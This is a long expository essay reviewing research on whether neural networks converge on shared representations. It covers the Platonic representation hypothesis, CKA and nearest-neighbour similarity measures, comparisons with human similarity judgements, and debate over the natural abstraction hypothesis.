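The same two networks can count as identical, half alike or mostly different, depending on how similarity is measured. With k = 1, the overlap is 1, because both networks put the apple nearest the pear, the bus nearest the car and the cat nearest the dog. With k = 2, it drops to 0.5. The apple's two nearest neighbours are the pear and the bus in the first network, but the pear and the car in the second, and every other item also shares one of its two neighbours across the networks. CKA is about 0.25 here, because for positions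 on a line it equals the squared correlation between them.

### What Huh and colleagues found

In their first test, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. They scored each model by how many of 19 image-classification tasks it could solve. They then took a set of 1,000 photographs, found each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation, and measured how much these neighbours overlapped between models. The models that solved more tasks were more alike than those that solved fewer.

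We would expect this pattern if each weak model had learned a different part of what the strong models know. But 49 of the 78 models had the same small architecture and differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Size can't explain the differences among those 49, and some may have been weak because their training images were strange.

The second test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. It measured how often images that a vision model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. However, the highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum of 1 was noise or a major difference.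 With CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even among models with the same type of input.

### Correcting for width and depth

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can get higher similarity scores than small ones even when their representations are unrelated.

One reason is width, which is how many numbers a network uses to represent each item. If two networks represented each of 1,024 items with 1,024 random numbers, their CKA would be about 0.5. With 4,096 numbers per item, it would be about 0.8. Width doesn't affect neighbour overlap this way, because the overlap expected by chance for n items is k/(n − 1) however wide the networks are. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more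 chances to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the images and finding the best match between layers again. They repeated this many times, then set the zero point at a score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded and kept a perfect score at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. In a further test, they found no agreement on the distances between close neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but probably not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

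The surviving trend and a result on video give the capacity explanation some support. Small video models had little neighbour overlap with language models of any size, but with larger video models, overlap rose as the language models improved. The weaker model in a pair seems to limit the agreement, as expected if it hasn't learned some of the distinctions that the stronger one makes.

### Larger pools of images

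*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) argued that Huh and colleagues had measured only coarse agreement, because the ten nearest neighbours in a pool of 1,024 images aren't necessarily very near. In a small pool, the closest match to a picture of a car may be some other vehicle for both models. In a large pool, a vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption that names the same model of car, so the two models disagree even though both matches are reasonable.

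Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters. They kept 1,024 images and captions as the starting points and enlarged the pool of possible neighbours to 15 million. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they counted the nearest 1% of the pool instead, the overlap stayed stable. Pairs of models with the same type of input still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools, so a large pool doesn't force the overlap down to zero.

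The trend with capability also depended on how many neighbours Koepke and colleagues counted. In a pool of a million, stronger language models no longer matched the vision model better on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1% of the pool. The increase in agreement between image and language models is therefore mostly about broad categories.

This is a problem for the capacity explanation, because both language models and vision models make the finer distinctions. When six language models read captions of photographs from the same category, they arranged the captions in nearly the same order of similarity, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Vision models also agreed well with each other. So the fine structure isn't limited to a few large models, but language models arrange it differently from vision models.

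Missing information could still be part of the reason, since captions leave out much of what a photograph contains. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. On a measure that ranks all the distances between images, this agreement reached 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Even 500 words omit a lot, so missing information can't be ruled out. But the remaining difference looks more like one of priorities, which need not shrink as both models grow.

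Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models in all. When they measured capability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models agreed with vision models less than the older models' trend predicted, and agreement seemed to level off. When they measured it by text prediction and common sense, the trend partly continued.

### Agreement about distances

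Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences by adding a local measure that depends on exact distances and a global one that ignores them.

To compare global structure without distances, You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links two networks have in common. After the same correction for width and depth, this score also rose with model size across the 204 pairs. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

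They then made the distances count. If two networks share a link but give it lengths d₁ and d₂, relative to the other distances in each network, the link counts for

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. For lengths that differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and for almost nothing when τ is 0.01. They applied the same rule to shared neighbours. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the score for spanning trees fell almost in step.

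Any stricter measure will give lower scores, so the fall is unsurprising. The rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative. Larger models' representations are more alike in which items are related, but it is much less clear that they are more alike in how closely those items are related.

The natural abstraction hypothesis can tolerate mismatched distances better than the Platonic representation hypothesis can. Two learners may both track a gear's speed and temperature, but one may give more weight to temperature. They would then disagree about how similar two gears are, despite having the same concepts. Matching distances would be strong evidence of a shared representation, but they aren't necessary for learners to share concepts.

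### Different tests of agreement

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that these studies seem to conflict because some test for stronger agreement than others. If two networks agree on every distance between items, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on each item's nearest neighbours. The reverse isn't true, so a pair of networks can pass a test based on neighbours and fail one based on distances without either test being wrong.

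They also found that some of the conflict comes from the details of the methods. The correction for width and depth subtracts a chance level, and for CKA that level varies between layers. When researchers correct the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level can determine how much they subtract. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA with vision models in four families of language models:

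| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance level grew at least as fast as the score, so the correction removed or reversed most of the trend. In Pythia, the score grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. It is therefore still unclear whether global similarity grows with size, and Gröger and colleagues' negative result may come partly from how they chose the layers. The evidence on the other side is also limited, since the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each.

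Neighbour overlap also depends on such choices. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, its trend with model size was 0.84 when Shi and colleagues prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, by trimming extreme values and then scaling every vector to the same length. When they only scaled the vectors, the trend was −0.92.

Shi and colleagues largely agree with Koepke and colleagues about the effect of pool size. As a pool grows, each item's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it, so the test compares finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a pool of photographs from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap fell more slowly between two vision models, and it hardly changed between Pythia models that differed only in their random starting points. How fast agreement fades at finer scales depends on how different the learners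 are.

The spanning-tree finding of You and colleagues mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they increased with model size.

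Shi and colleagues also built a small artificial world in which pairs of learners with different training objectives studied the same relation among the same items. With up to about 270 million examples, none of the 96 pairs agreed exactly on the order of the distances among eight test items, but with about 17 billion, 94 pairs did. The distances themselves never converged, because each objective stretches them differently. If real models differed only in this way, their disagreement about distances would be harmless. But when Shi and colleagues looked for such a stretch between pretrained vision and language models, it explained only about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what a simple linear rescaling explained, so those models disagree about more than scale.

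### Newer models and better captions

In November, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues asked again whether the trend had stopped (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026). They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, using several collections of captioned images. They measured the language models' capability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The correlation between a model's MMLU score and its neighbour overlap with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, and 0.26 on another set of short captions, too weak to distinguish from chance. It was 0.66 on DOCCI, whose careful, detailed descriptions were written by people. When Herbst and colleagues shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length wasn't the main reason for the difference. The levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues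 saw may therefore have come partly from poor captions, since neighbour overlap can't measure how similarly two models represent a picture if the caption barely describes it.

The trend was about as strong for ARC, a test of science questions, but was not significant for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This fits a version of the capacity explanation in which two models agree more when both have learned more about the same subject, since getting better at arithmetic would do little to make a language model arrange photographs as a vision model does.

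Herbst and colleagues also found that, on the better captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models rose above 0.3. That was higher than for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which are explicitly trained to match images with captions, though well below the roughly 0.5 for models with the same type of input. So 0.3 is substantial agreement. But they used ten neighbours in pools of 1,024, which measures only coarse agreement, so their results don't refute the finding that fine-grained agreement collapses.

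### Separating size from data and training

Larger models usually have more training data than smaller ones, and often better data and training methods. More data and longer training count as capacity in the sense used here, so convergence caused by either would still support the capacity explanation. But if developers increasingly copy each other's choice of web pages and architecture, their models will become more alike whether or not the models have room for more concepts, and that convergence would not support the explanation.

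Shared architecture can produce a lot of similarity without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained, randomly initialized language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that training drives models apart. The width effect could also inflate the untrained figure, but either way, a high score between two trained models isn't enough to show that they learned the same things.

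Pythia's developers trained every size of the model on the same text. The Pythia trend barely changed after the correction, which makes it the best evidence in these studies that size matters even when the data stay fixed. However, Pythia is only one family, and it was compared only with vision models. For vision models, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that alignment rose with the number of parameters within each architecture. Alignment also rose with the size of the training set in a family whose models were mostly trained on one dataset each.

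Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tried to separate the causes statistically. They measured the similarity of 435 pairs of representations and related it to the models' size, depth, width, training data, release year and type of input. Pairs were more alike when the less-trained model had seen more text or images, and when both models were recent. Because these properties tend to rise together, the analysis can't fully separate their effects. None of the models had more than four billion parameters, while the largest current language models have over a trillion.

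Bangachev and colleagues' experiment on word frequency avoids most of this difficulty because it varies the amount of data while keeping the models the same. They ranked common English words by frequency and compared how language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search) arranged each group of 500. The models agreed more about frequent words, and agreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is word frequency, just as the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The pattern held when they used only nouns, verbs or adjectives, and when they used only words that every model treats as a single token.

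This is good evidence that a shortage of data makes models differ. However, it suggests that the models estimate a rare word's position poorly, not that they lack the word altogether. Partial learning is only one way that too little data can lower a similarity score.

Bangachev and colleagues also suggest why neighbours could converge while distances don't. In their model, each item has the same small set of attributes in every network, but each network gives the attributes its own weights and adds some noise. Items that share many attributes are close together in any network with little noise, while the exact distances depend on the weights. If this is right, we should expect the mixed results of 2026 from learners that share a discrete set of concepts. But those results could also arise without discrete concepts.

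### Why similarity doesn't show nesting

Even a clear rise in similarity would not show whether a weaker model's concepts are nested in a stronger model's. Neighbour overlap and CKA are symmetric, giving the same score whichever network we start from, so they cannot show which model's concepts contain the other's.

A CKA score does not show whether one network's features are nested in another's. Suppose a strong network represents 100 independent features of equal variance, and a weak one represents only one of them. The weak network is perfectly nested in the strong one, but their CKA is only 1/√100, or 0.1. If two networks instead represent 100 such features each and share 90, their CKA is 0.9, although neither is nested in the other, because each has ten features that the other lacks.

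Similarity scores also don't identify the concepts a network represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a network responds the same way to horses and to cows seen in the dark, we can't tell from that response alone whether it represents "horse" and makes mistakes, or represents "horse or dimly lit cow". Measures based on how responses vary together can't distinguish these cases, so two networks could score as similar while representing different things. They could also represent the same things and reason about them differently.

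Most of the evidence compares strong models with other strong models, or language models of different strengths with a vision model. A test of nesting would compare a weak model directly with a strong one and measure how well each one's representation can be computed from the other's. In the grid world where one extra message makes learners switch from rows to columns, the larger learners all represent the grid the same way, but none of them keeps the row information that the smaller ones had.

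## Which differences remain between equally capable learners?

A small network may differ from a large one only because it has learned less. This explanation is weaker when two learners perform equally well, and weaker still when both perform about as well as any learner could. The predictive-gap bound implies that two nearly perfect predictors must each capture most of any concept that separate parts of the world reveal.

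Equal scores alone don't show that two learners have learned the same thing. The two coin-watchers with one bit of memory predicted about equally well, yet their concepts had nothing in common. When two learners have equal scores below the best possible score, each can have missed something different. It therefore matters how close their scores are to the best possible score, as well as to each other.

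### Two networks that draw the same skull

The closest match in performance comes from a toy problem. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows everything the network does. Researchers can draw each neuron's activity in the same way to see how the network builds up its output.

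The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations. Each visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site varied the weights and wiring of the networks that generated them. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The second network's picture looks identical to the original skull.

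The two networks look very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the 12 layers before the output look like patchwork, and the two sides don't seem to become symmetric until the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation" because it splits one concept into several copies and tangles unrelated concepts together.

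The difference between the networks also remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions in which the neurons vary together, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these tests because the trained network might have the same concepts but spread each one over a combination of neurons.

Too little capacity can't explain this difference. The architecture has room for the organised version, as the bred network shows, and the training data for the other network included every pixel. Too much capacity might explain it, since a network with spare room can store the same thing twice, and the bred network needs only 24 distinct neuron patterns. But when Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on the original wiring, before they rewrote it in layers, the training failed to reproduce the skull at all. A compact solution existed and this training method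 didn't find it, so the difference seems to come from how the two searches worked.

This comparison is still weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The mouth in a single picture has only one width, so the width has zero entropy, and a learner that has to reproduce only that picture gains nothing by representing the width separately. The bred network's ancestors, by contrast, drew many different pictures, and people chose among the variants.

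Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have fractured representations too. They cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese in all three trials. Since GPT-3 made mistakes, limited capacity could explain that case. Kumar and colleagues accept that such signs may fade as models grow, but argue that the fracture could persist beneath correct answers, as it does in the skull example.

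### Human judgements of similarity

By some measures, the best image models label photographs more accurately than the best individual people. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested whether more accurate models also group objects more as people do in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). They used 1.46 million answers from an online experiment in which people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. A network's odd one out is the object left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Guessing would match a third of the human answers, and because people disagree, no model could match more than about 67%.

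A network's accuracy at labelling ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had almost no correlation (0.099) with how human-like its answers were. The number of parameters had almost no correlation with this either. In a comparison close to a controlled experiment, networks with the same architecture but different training objectives had substantially different scores, while networks with different architectures and the same objective scored about the same.

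Much of the mismatch between networks and people came from how strongly the networks weighted features they already represented. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes these features, agreement with people improved even on objects left out of the fitting. The best models then matched 60–61.5% of the answers. Before this step, no group of models was best on every concept. Some ImageNet classifiers did better on vehicles than models trained on images with captions, but worse on animals. Afterwards, the models trained on the largest and most varied collections did best on almost every concept.

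Partial learning predicts that last pattern if the limit is data. The networks also captured the dimensions that matter most in human judgements better than minor ones, such as whether objects relate to sport or royalty. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because models trained on 400 million images did about as well as those trained on 6.6 billion. All of them fell short of the 64% reached by a statistical model built directly from people's answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that closing the gap would require a different kind of training signal.

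In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted a "teacher" model to human odd-one-out answers, used it to label a much larger set of ImageNet triplets, and fine-tuned existing models on those labels. They also collected new human judgements of three kinds: between broad categories, within a single category, and across the boundary between two categories.

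| Type of judgement | Original models | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models did worst on broad categories. One placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because the photographs shared colours, textures or backgrounds. Fine-tuning moved lizards closer to other animals without enlarging the network, so the network already had enough capacity to represent the broad category. Fine-tuning also made the models more similar to one another.

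Results on other tasks give the hypothesis some support. Given only one labelled example of each class, the fine-tuned models classified new images better in 32 of 40 comparisons. "Animal" therefore seems to be a useful concept that ordinary training did too little to make the networks use. But the networks learned the grouping from human answers, and people also chose the classes in the later tests, so the result doesn't show that a network would find these categories by itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general models that Google trained on both text and images, did only about as well as the better original image models, or slightly better. Broader training hadn't removed the difference in these models, though newer ones may do better.

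### Rules and the patterns they leave

If two learners differ only in capacity, the one with less should do no better than the other on any version of a task. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where people did better on one version and networks did better on another. The player tries to uncover all the red tiles in a grid of 49 covered tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles follow one of eight simple rules, such as forming a symmetrical pattern, a pyramid or a zigzag.

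For each rule, Kumar and colleagues made a second set of boards with nearly the same statistics, such as how often neighbouring tiles match, but without applying the rule. To make these boards, they trained a network to predict a missing tile from the others, then started from random boards and redrew the tiles one at a time from its predictions.

People did better than the networks on boards made from seven of the eight rules. The networks did better than people on seven of the eight sets of imitations, although the difference wasn't significant when Kumar and colleagues pooled all eight. This suggests that people used the rules and the networks used patterns that the rules produce.

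Limited experience could still be part of the reason. Each network had practised on the type of board it faced, whereas people had a lifetime of seeing shapes but no practice on the imitations, so each side may have lacked experience that the other had. This is a capacity explanation in the broad sense, but it predicts two learners with different gaps, not a weaker learner that has learned only part of what a stronger one has.

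### Language models that read alike

*Convergence Without Understanding* is the most direct attempt to separate how language models represent a problem from how they solve it. Its main comparison covers 14 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each model, the paper identifies the first layer at which a simple classifier can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The average CKA between models is 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that models encode problems similarly but work out the answers differently.

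The models' accuracies range from 24.5% to 70.9%, so they aren't equally capable. But similarity fell by more than 0.4 in 89 of the 91 pairs, including at least five of the seven pairs whose accuracies are within two percentage points of each other. Differences in overall ability therefore can't fully explain the drop. Limited capacity remains possible, because even the best-matched pair gets only about 71% of the problems right, and each model may have missed something different. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper separately reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

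The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (similarity 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Two models with about 70 billion parameters showed nearly the same difference, so extra size didn't remove it. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism that selects which words a model draws on, spreads thinly over a hard problem and leaves every model with a similarly vague representation. If so, high similarity can mean that neither model represents anything specific about the problem.

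Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* suggests that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas common-sense questions can be answered in many ways. This explanation came after the result. If it is right, equally capable learners should work alike on tasks with few workable solutions, but may differ on tasks with many.

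The paper's other surprising result, that untrained models are more alike than trained ones, depends partly on the measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found the same ordering with CKA for one pair of models, which scored about 0.8 before training and 0.01 after. Neighbour overlap gave the opposite ordering, with about 0.05 before training and 0.18 to 0.30 after. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the disagreement to a few extremely active neurons that dominate CKA in trained networks. This can't be the full explanation, because *Convergence Without Understanding* found untrained models more alike on neighbour overlap as well. However, it used whole problems instead of short concept pairs, and untrained networks may group long texts simply because the texts share words.

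Cárdenas Piepereit also asked what predicts similarity between trained models. Three of the four models in the study read text from left to right and came from different companies. The fourth, FLAN-T5, reads in both directions. CKA in the middle layers was 0.16 to 0.42 among the first three, and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. By this measure, architecture mattered more than the developer or the source of the training data. Neighbour overlap didn't separate the two groups.

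The study can't isolate the effect of architecture because it included only one bidirectional model, which also had a different training objective. It can't rule out capacity as an explanation either, since the models differ more than tenfold in size. The largest, Mistral-7B, was the only one that reliably placed synonyms close together at every layer tested, as we would expect if the smaller models had learned less.

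A second experiment tested whether one model could use another's internal states. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate states between models. Between left-to-right models, translated states could be matched to the right question among 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, but translations into FLAN-T5 did no better than chance. Inserting the translated states while the receiving model wrote text had a detectable effect in only one of three pairs, and in 23% of 30 trials. The inserted states usually carried over a theme, not an answer. For example, a state from "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle. Two models can apparently hold information that translates well between them and still use it differently.

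### Agreement from similar pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a rival explanation for these differences, which is that learners form the same concepts when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, and their agreement may break down when the pressures change. The essay compares this to evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have similar shapes because they all had to move efficiently through water. But that shape depends on having a backbone, and squid and octopuses, which don't have one, hunt in the same water with very different bodies.

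If this explanation is right, equally capable learners will still differ when their objectives, architectures or senses differ. The odd-one-out results fit this prediction, since the training objective mattered and size didn't. The two skulls also fit, since they came from different kinds of search.

The essay's main evidence is the contrast between standard image classifiers, which can mistake a slightly altered picture of an apple for a toaster, and more human-like ones trained on several resolutions at once. A standard classifier also disagrees with people about a picture that someone has adjusted to get the highest possible "apple" score from it, even though nobody is trying to fool it.

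An ordinary test score can hide such a difference almost completely. Suppose someone alters one photograph in a million, and the classifier gives its correct label a probability of one in a million. The classifier's loss on that photograph is about 20 bits, but this adds only 0.00002 bits to its average loss per photograph. Two learners can therefore have nearly perfect scores on ordinary photographs and very different concepts of an apple. The predictive-gap bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the observations used to measure the gap.

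A defender could reply that the standard classifier is simply a poor learner, in which case it is limited by its training rather than its size. Requiring consistent answers across resolutions doesn't increase a network's capacity, but it might teach the network that a cloud is still a cloud from further away, a fact that any learner that moved around would encounter. If so, the example fits both hypotheses.

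Several commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that its hypothesis differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis. One argued that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, because every learner has to predict well and save time and memory. They granted that if learners had to share more pressures than these, the natural abstraction hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting. Another commenter pointed out that wings evolved repeatedly because of the physics of flight, so the convergence and the laws behind it are parts of the same phenomenon. The wing example shows that convergence needs a cause in the world, but not that the world allows only one good solution.

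Other commenters argued about whether similarity depends on the learner. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their red, green and blue components may be scattered when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Learners might therefore agree only because they describe things in the same way. A defender replied that information theory avoids the choice of description. If we draw points from two bell curves and warp the picture until no clusters are visible, the points still carry the same information about which curve each came from. The reply works for learners that can undo the warping. A limited learner may not be able to, and if it must also discard information, it needs some standard for which errors matter.

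epicurus, a mathematician who commented on the essay, proposed a test. Train one learner on labels that another produces, then see whether the two agree on new inputs. Many different rules fit the training data equally well, so success on that data doesn't reveal which rule a learner has found. With yes-or-no labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 new inputs, and close agreement would be good evidence that the learners generalise alike. The choice of inputs would matter, though. A standard classifier and a person would pass on everyday photographs of apples and fail on altered ones.

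### When people are the limited learners

People have limited capacity too, although the comparisons with them so far have treated the human concept as the one a network should match. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes a view in which either the person or the network may be the limited one. Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI studying the insides of neural networks, confirmed that the description was fairly accurate.

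On this view, people can easily understand very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah expected this trend to last until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

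Capacity can therefore explain why a person and a model differ, whichever is more capable. A weaker model may be unable to hold a human concept, and a person may be unable to hold a stronger model's concept, just as nobody can hold the full DNA pattern that similar trees share. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, Olah guessed that it had abstractions that human players lack, but hoped that people could still learn them with enough effort. evhub suspected that the alien stage partly reflects the limits of an unaided human observer, and that someone with AI assistance might continue to understand the models.

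If the model is the limited learner, its concepts should be a subset of people's, and if people are the limited ones, the reverse should hold. Olah's view fits neither prediction exactly, because muddled concepts are distorted rather than missing, and models that move away from human concepts may be replacing them instead of adding to them, much like the grid learner that switches from rows to columns.

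The evidence for the first half of this explanation is limited. In the 2022 odd-one-out study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, more accurate classifiers weren't noticeably more human-like, but the study measured how networks group objects, not how clear their concepts are. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who reviewed evhub's post about a year later, noted that the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron can fail to resemble anything recognizable. He doubted that anyone could be confident about what such neurons represent without knowing how the network constructs them.

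Filan also suggested a test for the second half. Mathematicians have an exact theory of the last stage of a Go game, but Filan knew of nobody who had checked whether the strongest programs contain it. If people are the limited learners in Go, we might expect a program that beats them to have this theory along with whatever they are missing. But greater capacity could also leave the program without the theory, if it can search the remaining moves so thoroughly that it doesn't need a summary.

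## When do the hedges explain away too much?

If the best Go programs turned out to lack the mathematicians' theory of the endgame, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could say that the programs had too little capacity to learn it, or so much that they didn't need it. Either explanation might be true. But if capacity can explain any missing concept, no missing concept can count against the hypothesis. Defenders can also use several other explanations in this way.

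### Four excuses for a missing concept

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood asks when a difference between two systems' concepts would refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose two systems explore the same world with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other has a black-and-white one. Only the first forms the concept "blue". Few people would conclude that blue isn't a natural abstraction, because the cameras explain the difference.

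A difference in environment can explain a missing concept equally well. Someone from North Sentinel Island, whose people have almost no contact with the outside world, probably has no concept of a laptop. Harwood adds that the islander would become a counterexample if they moved to a city, worked as a programmer and used a laptop for ten hours a day, but still didn't form the concept.

A tarantula could have extensive exposure to Bulgarian history and politics without forming the concept of Bulgaria, because its brain is physically too limited.

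The last excuse is a difference in goals. People don't live on nectar, so they don't recognise the dance honeybees use to signal flowers about 40 metres away. Researchers who wanted to understand bees learned what the dance means, but only after years of study. Harwood objects to calling convergence natural when one system has to set out to learn the other's concepts. The pixel game illustrates the same point about goals without the differences in senses and brains that complicate the comparison with bees.

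Each excuse is reasonable by itself, but together they turn the hypothesis into the claim that a wide variety of systems share concepts if they have similar senses, environments, physical limits and goals. Harwood thinks this stretches the phrase "wide variety" and comes dangerously close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which systems agree if they are the same in every respect.

Limiting the hypothesis to similar learners does not limit it to identical ones, and a claim about very similar learners can still be false. The networks that learned group composition had the same architecture and task, yet they learned different representations. However, the hedged hypothesis loses much of its value for alignment, which depends on agreement between people and AI systems that may differ from them in all four ways.

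The word "most" makes it even easier to dismiss counterexamples. A commenter on *Natural Abstractions* asked which cognitive systems the hypothesis covers, and suggested that if it means animal brains and artificial neural networks, its defenders should say so. Without that clarification, the commenter could answer any evidence of a missing concept with "well the hypothesis is only most". Unlike the example of the black-and-white camera, which explains why the concept of blue is missing, this answer gives no reason for the gap. Nobody has said how many exceptions the hypothesis allows or how to count the learners.

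### What the defenders reply

One defender, replying to *Abstractions are not Natural*, accepted only one of the four conditions, that learners need mostly the same environment. In the defender's view, learners don't need similar senses, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, for example, but all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The defender said learners also don't need similar physical limits, pressures or goals, and that a lack of convergence among learners with different goals is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. But the defender added that the goals and pressures must reward fairly general abilities, and that the learners must acquire those abilities.

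Wentworth has explained why general abilities should make such a difference. When players find out how to win a game only near the end, they do well to start by gathering resources, information and general-purpose tools. They have a reason to learn many concepts they may never need, and to pick up new ones quickly. Agents that face many goals of this kind should end up with much the same concepts.

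Even a strange goal may call for ordinary concepts. Suppose someone cares only about where one particular gas molecule will be much later. Collisions magnify small measurement errors so quickly that, without extremely precise measurements, nothing predicts the position better than the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Wentworth allows an exception for someone who cares only about the tenth binary digit of the position. They can't predict that digit at all, so they have no use for any summary of the gas.

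Defenders can also reject an excuse they are offered. Harwood imagined a person with only a sense of smell, who would presumably form different concepts from other people. A commenter answered that deafblind people can use all the concepts that others do, and mentioned Helen Keller and Tadoma, a method of following speech by touching the speaker's face. This is good evidence that people can reach the same concepts through different senses, but weaker evidence about other learners, since Keller had a human brain and human teachers.

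None of this helps with the tarantula, which doesn't have general abilities. The defence for weak learners is that concepts are discrete, so these learners may use different subsets of the natural abstractions but shouldn't use a continuous range of concepts. This gives the hypothesis back the content that the excuse of limited capacity had removed. If small learners' concepts changed smoothly as a researcher varied the learners' goals, that would count against the hypothesis, even though every learner was too small to learn everything. Defenders still need to say how far apart two concepts must be to count as separate, since they also allow the edges of concepts to blur a little.

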